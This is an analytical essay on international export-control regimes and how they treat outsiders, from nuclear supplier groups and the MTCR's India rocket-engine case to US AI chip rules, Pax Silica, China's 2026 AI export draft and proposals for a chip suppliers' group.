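Some sales fail without a refusal. In Britain in 2025, exporters withdrew or officials stopped 1,226 applications for standard licences, more than twice the number refused. Officials stop an application when the exporter does not supply information they requested. Some exporters had probably lost the order or made a mistake, while others may have expected a refusal. The figures do not separate these cases, and they cannot include companies that turned a customer away without applying.

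Licensing delays can also prevent a purchase. A factory that can plan around a two-month wait may go to another supplier if the wait is six months. The American office that licenses dual-use exports took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. But in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American technology exporters, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The sample leaned towards semiconductor companies, so it is weak evidence about pumps or laboratory equipment. Chip companies reported an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 even for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan.

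### Does withholding technology slow weapons programmes?

Denying technology to peaceful users is easier to justify if the same technology would have helped someone build a weapon. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they faced military threats. This supports the suppliers' caution, but some governments may have sought civilian help because they already wanted the option of a bomb, in which case the help did not create their interest in weapons. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

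*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is more reassuring. It found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. Miller argues that a power programme increases a country's technical ability but makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more expensive. The two studies measure different things, since a cooperation agreement may involve training or research and never lead to a power station. Together, they support selling reactors with inspections attached more than refusing to sell them.

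Researchers also disagree about how much controls achieve against a government determined to build a bomb. Koch (2019) argues in *Frustration and Delay* that controls have slowed weapons programmes even when they could not stop them. The delay is hard to measure because the countries that tried to build a bomb after the 1970s differed from the earlier ones in more than their access to suppliers. Many had less industry, and some faced sanctions or military attack. Their programmes might have taken longer than the early American or Soviet ones even without export controls.

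Kemp (2014) is more sceptical. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* examines the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and concludes that nearly any state could build a simple 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or goods that suppliers can control. Koch and Kemp could both be right. Controls can slow a government that chooses to buy better parts abroad, as Pakistan did, even if it could build everything itself. They would do less against a government that chose a simple design and made its own parts.

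None of these four studies measures what peaceful buyers lost. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It follows American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. The companies became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls did not target. Refusal rates do not capture this kind of loss. A cartel restricts sales to raise its members' profits, but these American companies' profits fell, and they lost about $130 billion in market value. The study is about American controls on China, so it cannot show how the supplier groups' lists affect trade elsewhere.

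### Russian rocket engines for India

The critics' strongest single case concerns satellites. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad, for two cryogenic engines and the technology to make more. India needed a more powerful upper stage for its rocket to launch heavy communications satellites into high orbits. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which produce a lot of thrust for their weight but have to be kept extremely cold. American and French companies had also offered engines, reportedly at much higher prices.

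The United States said the deal broke the MTCR's guidelines. Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the group, but American law allowed sanctions on foreign organisations that traded in items on the MTCR's list. In May 1992 Washington imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos, cutting them off from American government contracts and licensed exports. The MTCR did not decide on the sanctions and had no power to impose any.

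Russia had inherited the contract and wanted American cooperation in space. In July 1993 it agreed not to transfer the technology. In September the United States agreed to let Russia launch a limited number of commercial satellites, and Russia became a partner in what is now the International Space Station. India renegotiated its contract and eventually received seven finished stages, but not the knowledge needed to build them.

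India began developing its own cryogenic stage in 1994. It first flew one of the Russian stages in April 2001. The Indian stage failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded on its second in January 2014, almost 23 years after the original contract. The sanctions did not cause all of this delay. In 1994 Indian police arrested the scientist in charge of the cryogenic project on spying charges that later proved false, and cryogenic engines are difficult to build even for countries with long experience. With Russian help, though, India would probably have had its own stage years earlier.

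The American objection had a basis in the MTCR's rules, which put rocket stages and the plants that make them in the stricter Category I. Satellite launchers and long-range missiles also have a lot in common, as India showed in 1989 when it tested the Agni missile with a first stage taken from its SLV-3 satellite launcher. American officials could believe that ISRO wanted to launch satellites and still worry that its knowledge might later be used in missiles.

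But a cryogenic engine is a poor choice for a modern missile. Its fuel boils away, so crews have to load it shortly before launch, whereas armed forces want missiles they can store and fire quickly. In April 2012, nearly two years before its cryogenic stage first worked, India tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of about 5,000 km. Withholding the technology hindered India's satellite launcher more than its missiles.

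Many Indians concluded that the real aim was to keep a cheap competitor out of the launch business. The higher American and French bids fit that explanation, and so do India's continued payments to the French-based company Arianespace to launch its heavier satellites. But in 1992 India was still years away from selling launches. The settlement also gave Russia, a much more capable competitor, a larger place in the market, which makes it less likely that the aim was to protect American companies.

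The launch agreement of September 1993 is the clearest example of cartel-like behaviour in the episode, because it limited output and restrained prices. It allowed Russia eight commercial launches to high orbit by the end of 2000, besides one already arranged, and required the two governments to consult if Russia bid more than 7.5% below Western prices. However, this was a trade agreement between two governments, meant to protect Western launch companies, and the MTCR had no part in it. Commercial interests clearly shaped the settlement, but there is much less evidence that they caused the original objection.

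### Who bore the cost

That decision delayed India and cost it money, although India belonged to neither the MTCR nor the NPT and had broken no treaty by ordering the engines. The MTCR's guidelines say they are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to weapons. That condition gave India little protection, because almost any space programme could contribute something to a missile. The critics are right that controls have held back peaceful technology, at least where suppliers could not separate it from military uses or did not trust the buyer to keep the two separate.

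A fairly small group of states has the most reason to complain about refusals. Pakistan, and India until 2008, lost most nuclear trade by refusing full-scope safeguards. Britain's figures suggest that Chinese companies now face far more refusals than most buyers, mainly because of concern about China's military. American controls can be close to a complete ban for particular companies. Between April and December 2025, Washington approved only 16 new licences for companies on its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations.

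There is little public evidence that the groups regularly deny ordinary civilian technology to an NPT member such as Malaysia or Egypt. These countries more often face smaller obstacles, such as paperwork, delays and suppliers who would rather avoid a complicated sale. Those obstacles may matter a great deal to a small laboratory, but nobody seems to have measured them across countries.

If governments published more licensing statistics, it would help to test the complaint. Britain publishes the number of licences it issues and refuses for each destination, so Malaysia can check how often Britain refuses sales to Malaysian buyers. It cannot do the same for the EU as a whole or for the NSG.

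## How chip-supplying states coordinate now

The limits on advanced AI chips began in October 2022 as American regulations, not as the rules of a supplier group. The United States has since brought other governments closer to them through a private understanding, matching national control lists, bilateral deals and a supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica. China, the main target, has expanded its own controls on rare earths, and a draft of October 2026 would do the same for AI technology.

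### Why a few states are enough

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the processors that train AI models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese companies lead in several other chipmaking machines and in the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon.

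The NSG needs 48 members partly because pumps, valves and machine tools come from so many countries. A handful of governments can cut off most of the supply of leading-edge chips, so their officials can settle much in private talks without forming a group.

The handful of supplier states do not have equal power. American law claims authority over many foreign goods made with American software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. Washington can therefore restrict what TSMC sells to China without Taiwan's consent. Wassenaar gives its members no such power over one another. In 2018 SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML. The machine was on Wassenaar's list, but the Dutch government had the authority to decide whether to license the export. The United States reportedly campaigned to stop the Dutch from granting a licence, according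 to the *South China Morning Post*. ASML has never delivered such a machine to China.

### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published rules requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded stated levels of processing power and data-transfer speed. The rules also covered equipment for Chinese factories making advanced chips, and they barred Americans from supporting such factories without permission. The department said it acted because China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, including work on weapons of mass destruction, and to carry out surveillance and other human rights abuses.

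Chinese buyers could read the exact thresholds but had no chance to contest them beforehand. The department invited public comments, but the main provisions took effect within two weeks, well before the comment period closed. American officials had also been urging the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict equipment sales, but imposed the US controls before either had agreed.

A year later the department extended the chip licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because it feared that Chinese companies would obtain chips through them. These countries became subject to the controls mainly because of their location and trading partners.

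### The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chip-making equipment in Washington in late January 2023. The three governments published no text at the time, and apparently none of them has since, so outsiders cannot be sure that a single agreed document exists.

They can read the national rules that followed. In March the Dutch trade minister told parliament in a letter that the government would control more lithography machines on security grounds. The letter did not mention China or ASML. The Dutch published their regulation at the end of June, and it took effect on 1 September. Japan's trade ministry proposed controls on 23 types of equipment on 31 March, took public comments and put the controls into force in July. The ministry said the controls were not aimed at any particular country.

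Buyers thus learned the rules within about five months, much sooner than with the London guidelines of the 1970s. But the London suppliers eventually published their common terms, while the 2023 deal remains private. A Chinese factory manager can look up which Dutch machines need a licence, but neither the manager nor Dutch legislators can find out whether the Netherlands promised Washington anything about repairing machines already sold.

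The understanding also changed who counts as an insider. When the United States tightened its equipment controls in December 2024, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries from the part that covers machines made abroad. South Korea and Taiwan, which together make most of the world's advanced chips, were not exempt. In August 2025 the United States also withdrew the standing permissions that let Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their factories in China, and later replaced them with yearly approvals. South Korea had no vote on these decisions, although it has one in all three older groups.

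### Controls that Russia could not veto

Wassenaar was the obvious place to agree a wider list because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all belong to it, although Taiwan does not. Russia is also a member, and after invading Ukraine in 2022 it used the consensus rule to block proposed additions.

Some members responded by adopting the blocked items as national controls. Spain did so in 2023, and Britain, France and Canada followed in 2024 with closely matching entries for quantum computers, the cryogenic equipment they need, and certain chip technologies. In September 2024 the United States published its own version. It included a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls and a public table showing which countries qualified for which items. A year later the European Commission added the items to the EU's dual-use list, and the change took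 effect in November 2025.

Unlike the older groups, the American table offers a benefit that a country can obtain by passing a law, without a vote by existing members. Türkiye, for example, could not block Cyprus from getting it. But Washington alone judges whether a country's controls are equivalent. The governments that agreed on the common wording also did so without any public forum, whereas non-members can at least attend Wassenaar's briefings in Vienna. Many non-members copy the EU's list, so these controls will reach them anyway.

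### Three tiers for AI chips

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a framework for AI diffusion that extended the chip controls to the whole world and divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. All other countries fell into a middle tier, where each could import roughly 50,000 of the most advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and approved data-centre companies had separate limits.

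These were national quotas, which none of the older groups has ever set. A nuclear supplier judges the buyer and the intended use, so an acceptable buyer can in principle order as much as it likes. Under the caps, a university in Portugal that posed no risk could have lost an order because other Portuguese buyers had used up the country's allowance. In form, the caps were closer to a cartel in the economic sense than anything in the NSG's guidelines, although the sellers were the rule's angriest opponents. The American semiconductor industry complained that the administration had rushed out the rule without properly consulting the industry.

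Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Two European Commissioners responded the same day that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The rule gave only a general reason for the top tier, which was that its members cooperated closely with Washington and guarded against diversion. It did not assess the other countries individually, so Poland, a NATO ally, could not tell from it why Finland had qualified and Poland had not.

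The rule's 120-day comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the day most of its requirements were due to take effect. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Middle-tier governments thus got rid of a condition they disliked, which Egypt has never managed to do with the additional protocol. But Nvidia had lobbied for the same result and a new president had taken office, so it is hard to say how much the foreign complaints mattered.

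### Sales to China, the Gulf and India

With the tiers gone, Washington went back to the earlier licence requirements and negotiated large sales one country at a time.

The United States has relaxed its controls on selling some powerful AI chips to China but kept them strict for the most advanced ones. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a processor one generation behind its best, and that the government would take a 25% share. A rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for chips of roughly that class with case-by-case review. It requires testing in the United States and limits sales to China to half of what the maker sells at home. Licence applications for stronger chips still faced a presumption of denial. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in October 2026, still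 described the controls on cutting-edge chips as helping to keep American AI companies ahead, though Chinese rivals were finding ways around them.

The 25% share is new in export control. It gives the government a commercial motive to approve sales, so critics can cite it as evidence that security was not the only consideration. It does not support the usual charge that suppliers withhold technology, because the money comes from sales the government allows.

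The Gulf states still need licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors. The department said both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the agreed terms. A third Gulf state could see that a deal was possible, but not what it would have to promise.

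India was in the middle tier of the abandoned framework, but it was not among the countries added to the licence requirement in 2023, so its companies generally need no licence. In a joint trade statement in February 2026, India and the United States said they would increase trade in graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI.

Congress may change some of this. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to countries such as China. It approved the MATCH Act in April, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. That bill would press allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment. Committee approval is an early stage, but the executive branch has similar aims. The same bulletin reported in August that American licensing for China had become stricter in 2025 and that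 coordination with allies focused on equipment.

Some countries outside these talks have adjusted their laws. In July 2025 Malaysia, a hub for data centres and chip packaging, began requiring permits for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. It took on some of the enforcement but gained no vote, like a state that follows the NSG's guidelines without belonging to the group.

### Pax Silica

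The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its founders included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). India was not in the first group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, but it joined within months.

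By mid-2026 the Pax Silica coalition had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. None of the three older groups has admitted a member since 2017. Joining Pax Silica is easier partly because membership changes so little. Its declaration is not binding, and each partner makes its own arrangements with Washington, so existing members have less reason to fear what a newcomer might block. Bean, who supports the initiative, reports criticism that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

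Pax Silica's purpose also differs from that of the older groups. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs it, told the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, that winning the AI race required making "American-led systems" the global default. He described a contest for market share in which partners would help American technology win, whereas the NSG expressly ruled out coordinated marketing in 1997. Critics could cite Helberg's remarks as evidence that Pax Silica has a commercial motive.

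Partners have their own reasons for joining Pax Silica. The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU in June 2026, and said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that the initiative would improve coordination among "trusted allies and partners" and create opportunities for European business. It also presented its signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, which is an odd claim about a coalition meant to spread American systems. The Commission may hope to gain more influence over supply chains from inside the coalition.

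On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed a common framework for identifying sensitive technology and infrastructure that need protection. The technology includes software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications.

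This is the nearest thing to a founding text for a chip suppliers' group, but it lacks the technical list and conditions of supply that the NSG had by 1978. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it also creates no trade bans or treaty duties. The signatories propose five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation and one on security and resilience, and call for stronger enforcement of national policies.

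The signatories are also an odd group for controlling chips. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, did not sign. Five of the ten that did (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle tier of the 2025 framework. Within two years, Washington had gone from limiting how many chips they could buy to asking them to help decide which technologies need protection.

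Pax Silica may also affect countries that have not joined. Bean describes a pilot project in Panama to modernise ports and customs, with shipment tracking that could help enforce export controls on chips. A planned second phase includes Indonesia, which was not a member when Bean wrote.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the signatories' own companies of a market. The declaration bans nothing, so "blockading" is a strong word, although several signatories restrict sales to China under their own laws. The commentary is right that a few countries are defining which AI technologies are sensitive, and much of the world,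 including nearly all of Africa and Latin America, was absent from San Francisco.

### China as a supplier

China dominates the mining and especially the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and chip-making equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences to export seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed authority over some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China had long objected to American laws that reach goods made abroad in a similar way. The October rules also required individual review of orders for advanced chip production.

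China's commerce ministry published the October measures as finished rules. It said it had notified some governments beforehand through existing dialogues. Such notice is less than the consultation China demands from the supplier groups. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licensing requirements.

In June 2026 China's commerce ministry set out new arrangements for the public to report breaches of its controls on strategic minerals (MOFCOM, 2026). Five days later it banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies and research institutes, and forbade foreigners to pass on Chinese-made items to them. It put another 20 Japanese organisations on a watch list, which means stricter checks and no general licences, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese research centre on trade controls. Both lists are public,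 so a Japanese company can check whether it is on them, whereas a company named in an NSG denial notice may never find out.

The published reasons are harder to accept. In July, a day after the EU put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on its Russia sanctions list, MOFCOM restricted exports to 14 EU entities. It said it was responding to the EU's "egregious acts" but also fulfilling China's "non-proliferation and other international obligations". The matching number makes retaliation the more convincing explanation. Here China used non-proliferation as cover for other aims, as critics have long accused Western suppliers of doing.

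### The draft controls of October 2026

China handled its AI controls more openly. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies, including AI systems that write and alter malicious software. It would require licences for the other 26, including AI tools that help find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also covers models trained on sensitive national data and the design of advanced AI chips built from parts stacked or mounted side by side.

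In an interview published the same day, the ministry's spokesman explained that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, that the tools might endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them, and that the government wanted AI to remain under human control. Officials had already consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies, and now wanted comments from the wider public. He did not mention consulting foreign governments or buyers. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any specific country, much as Wassenaar's founders said of their arrangement in 1996.

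The controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. They would cover a developer installing a restricted model on a Malaysian bank's own servers in Kuala Lumpur, but not the bank using a Chinese model through a website or an app. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the controls. New open-source releases, Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and joint research using foreign resources would qualify for nearly automatic licences. According to Xinhua, the spokesman said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

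Comments closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day the draft appeared. By 22 October two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. Registration is milder than a ban, so outsiders had time to object before the heavier rules took effect, unlike buyers of American chips in October 2022.

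China usually argues that supplier groups should treat all states alike, but one provision offers better terms to members of its own organisation. The spokesman promised easier exports for capacity-building and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The NSG, by contrast, insists that its guidelines give members no preference over other buyers.

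### Compared with the older groups

The table applies the five things that a supplier group can give outsiders to the newer arrangements.

| | Older groups | American chip rules | 2023 understanding | Pax Silica | China's AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lists and guidelines public | Thresholds public; Gulf terms private | Joint terms private; national rules public | Declarations public | List and exemptions public |
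| Reasons | Some, mainly for list changes | Published with the rules | None for the joint terms | General aims | Published with the draft |
| Consultation | Mostly briefings after decisions | Public comments, often after rules take effect | Through national procedures, if at all | No known public procedure | A month of public comment |
| Entry | Consensus of members | None; exemptions for some countries with matching controls | None known | Quick; no known criteria | None; better terms for members of another body |
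| Review | None outside the licensing government | Exporter may appeal to the licensing agency | None known | None | None outside China announced |

The newer arrangements are often better at giving reasons and taking public comment because individual governments publish them as national regulations, which usually come with an explanation and sometimes a consultation. In the NSG, 48 members have to agree on every sentence of an explanation. But an American comment period mostly serves American companies, which know the procedure and have lawyers in Washington. A Kenyan ministry may submit comments, but it doesn't get the briefing that an NSG or Wassenaar chair could offer.

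Chip export rules are much less stable than the NSG's. The NSG's full-scope safeguards condition has lasted since 1992 with one large exception. In the 16 months after September 2024, Washington created an exemption for countries with matching controls, announced quotas for most of the world, withdrew them, licensed large sales to the Gulf and allowed sales to China of a chip it had previously blocked. No member has a veto that could slow such changes. A non-member can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that may change after the next summit.

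In December 2022 China brought a complaint against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid export restrictions but allow exceptions for security. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security matters, and the case has apparently never reached a panel.

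## What the record suggests for a chip suppliers' group

Several researchers want the states that supply advanced chips to form a standing group, alongside Wassenaar or in its place. Some want to hold back China, while others want to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. How the group treated states outside it would depend largely on which of these aims its members chose.

### Groups aimed at China

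In *COCOM's daughter?*, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a group of "techno-democracies" to work alongside the older groups. They cited Russia's veto in most of those groups and argued that none had a mandate to deal with human rights abuses or with China's pursuit of "strategic economic dominance". To join, a government would need the legal power to restrict exports to a named country, which most American allies lacked, and enough staff to enforce the rules. In return, its companies would trade more freely with other members, and most American rules on foreign-made goods would no longer apply to its exports.

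*It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published in Just Security in 2026, proposes a narrower plan that would start with chip-making equipment and six members: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Two bills in Congress would support it. The STRIDE Act would direct the State Department to negotiate common controls, and the MATCH Act would extend American law to the equipment exports of allies that did not match American rules in time. CoCom had similar backing from a 1951 American law under which countries could lose aid if they let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc. The MATCH Act could subject even founding members to rules they had no part in making, and the Dutch government opposes it as an infringement of its sovereignty.

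Some AI companies also want a Western arrangement. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told leaders they should cooperate on trade in chips and critical components and exclude China from that trade, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

CoCom's history gives some reason to doubt that such a group would hold together. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) attributes CoCom's success less to its design than to its members' agreement that the Soviet Union was the main threat and to American dominance of the world economy and key technologies. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that Europe now worries more about Russia than about China and has reason to be suspicious of the United States. Wassenaar took almost three years to negotiate, whereas the MATCH Act would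 give allies less than one year. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes a grand agreement between Europe and the United States as unfeasible for now, but suggests that a club of democracies might work later.

### Groups that outsiders could join

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a bargain loosely modelled on the NPT. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and keep chips and cloud computing from states that might undercut the agreement. Most states willing to accept these terms could join, and those due to receive benefits would help design the package from the start. The group might at first look like CoCom, but with procedures to restrain its most powerful members. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but thinks that if China learned to make its own advanced chips, the group would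 be much weaker without it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set safety rules for advanced AI and check whether each state enforced them. States that passed could import the best chips in large quantities, and those that failed could try again later. Belfield expects critics to call this an unfair hierarchy, as they do the NPT, but replies that existing American controls offer China no way to regain access.

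In *COCOM 2.0*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, Bhandari (2024) gives more attention to countries that neither make the equipment nor threaten anyone. Bhandari would admit some of them, partly because Chinese companies may have evaded the American rules through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. Admission would partly answer the complaint about having no vote on the rules, at least for the countries that got in. Bhandari would also let chip companies attend as observers and comment on rules before governments issued them.

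*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give more power to a central council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. The council would set technical limits for chips and sort buyers into classes that determined whether they could receive chips and how many. The paper cites Wassenaar as its model, but the classes would be closer to the three American tiers of January 2025. The choice of parent body would also matter a great deal to outsiders, since most have a seat at the United Nations but not at the G7.

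### The case for a different model

Some researchers think the nuclear comparison is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear system "essentially an export cartel", but its objection is practical rather than about fairness. It argues that a cartel works only if buyers cannot get the goods elsewhere, and that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs. The article argues instead for standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

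Stewart (2023), the historian of the London talks, argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states must agree on what a danger is before they will act on it together. India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led nuclear suppliers to agree on the danger. Chip suppliers have had no comparable shock, and they disagree about whether the danger is AI itself or China's use of it.

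A universal body would remove the complaint that excluded states have no vote on the rules. In July 2026 the United Nations brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, 2026). OpenAI had said in May that it supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, proposing a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI and verify the cap by tracking chips. It acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

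A universal body is unlikely to take over export licensing soon. The 53 states that have consistently voted against China's resolutions include the main chip suppliers' closest partners, and the suppliers can act without anyone else's consent.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A buyer of nuclear goods can cite Article IV of the NPT and can offer full-scope safeguards in return for supply. A chip buyer has no such treaty right and no standard inspection to offer. Outsiders therefore have a weaker legal case against a chip suppliers' group but a stronger complaint about fairness, because an honest buyer has no recognised way to prove its honesty.

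Researchers have proposed substitutes. Belfield suggests a register of advanced chips, which could start with reports from only six companies, and random audits of data centres to confirm the chips are still there. A supplier could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that many buyers would welcome chips that could prove compliance with licence conditions. These checks are mostly still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, but do not themselves provide a way to do so.

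Some of the proposed checks would also give suppliers more power than IAEA inspectors have. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless an outside party kept renewing a digital certificate, whereas an inspector can report a violation at a reactor but cannot shut the reactor down. A government that refused to let Washington disable its chips remotely might still accept audits by a neutral agency, but no such agency exists yet for chips.

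Chips have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, as O'Keefe acknowledges. A refusal to export them can therefore hold back a hospital or a university as easily as a weapons laboratory, which strengthens outsiders' claim to access. Suppliers can reply that their controls cover very few chips. Belfield and several co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. But China's argument about the 1% of world trade under export control applies here too, because a small share can contain the goods that matter most.

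Buyers also have to keep buying, since new chips soon make the previous generation uncompetitive. A country that loses access can rent computing power abroad, so a refusal does less harm than one would expect from the number of chips withheld. But renting leaves the country dependent on another government's decisions. In June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, according to a separate Brookings analysis of the choices facing middle powers.

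Demand for chips is worldwide, but supply is more concentrated than in the nuclear trade. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. A buyer refused an Nvidia processor therefore has few good alternatives, whereas one refused a German pump may find a Japanese one. This makes the charge that suppliers act as a cartel more plausible for chips than for pumps, so chip suppliers have a stronger duty to justify a refusal.

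Governments openly use chip controls against a rival, and this difference helps the outsiders' case most. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the American licensing office, revised its chip rules, it cited China's goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and an American law that calls for the United States to keep its lead in science and technology. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended safeguards on data centres in the Gulf to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. Both countries are American partners, so the recommendation is better evidence of frozen inequality than anything in the NSG's guidelines.

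The resentment this can cause has a nuclear precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

Suppliers can fairly say that no state has to arm its rival. That answers China's objection but not Vietnam's, since Vietnam faces restrictions mainly because chips might pass through it. Controls are easier to defend to third countries when they target terrorists or other rogue actors, as they do in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which cites the NSG and the Australia Group as models. A chip group could say which controls guard against catastrophic misuse and which are meant to slow China. Many chips would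 be subject to both kinds, but third countries would at least know which restrictions they could escape by accepting checks.

### Publishing the rules early

The London suppliers published their guidelines partly because leaks had made them look like a cartel. A chip group could avoid that by publishing its founding text, control list and conditions of supply when they took effect, so that it would have to defend its real terms rather than outsiders' guesses about them.

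Governments have a reason to avoid giving long notice of new controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that delaying its October 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Bhandari raises the same problem about consultation in a larger group. According to Just Security, Chinese companies rushed to buy older lithography machines after the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in 2023 and before the Dutch changed their rules. The terms of that understanding were private, but news of a deal was enough to start the buying, so the episode supports a short gap between agreement and enforcement rather than secret rules.

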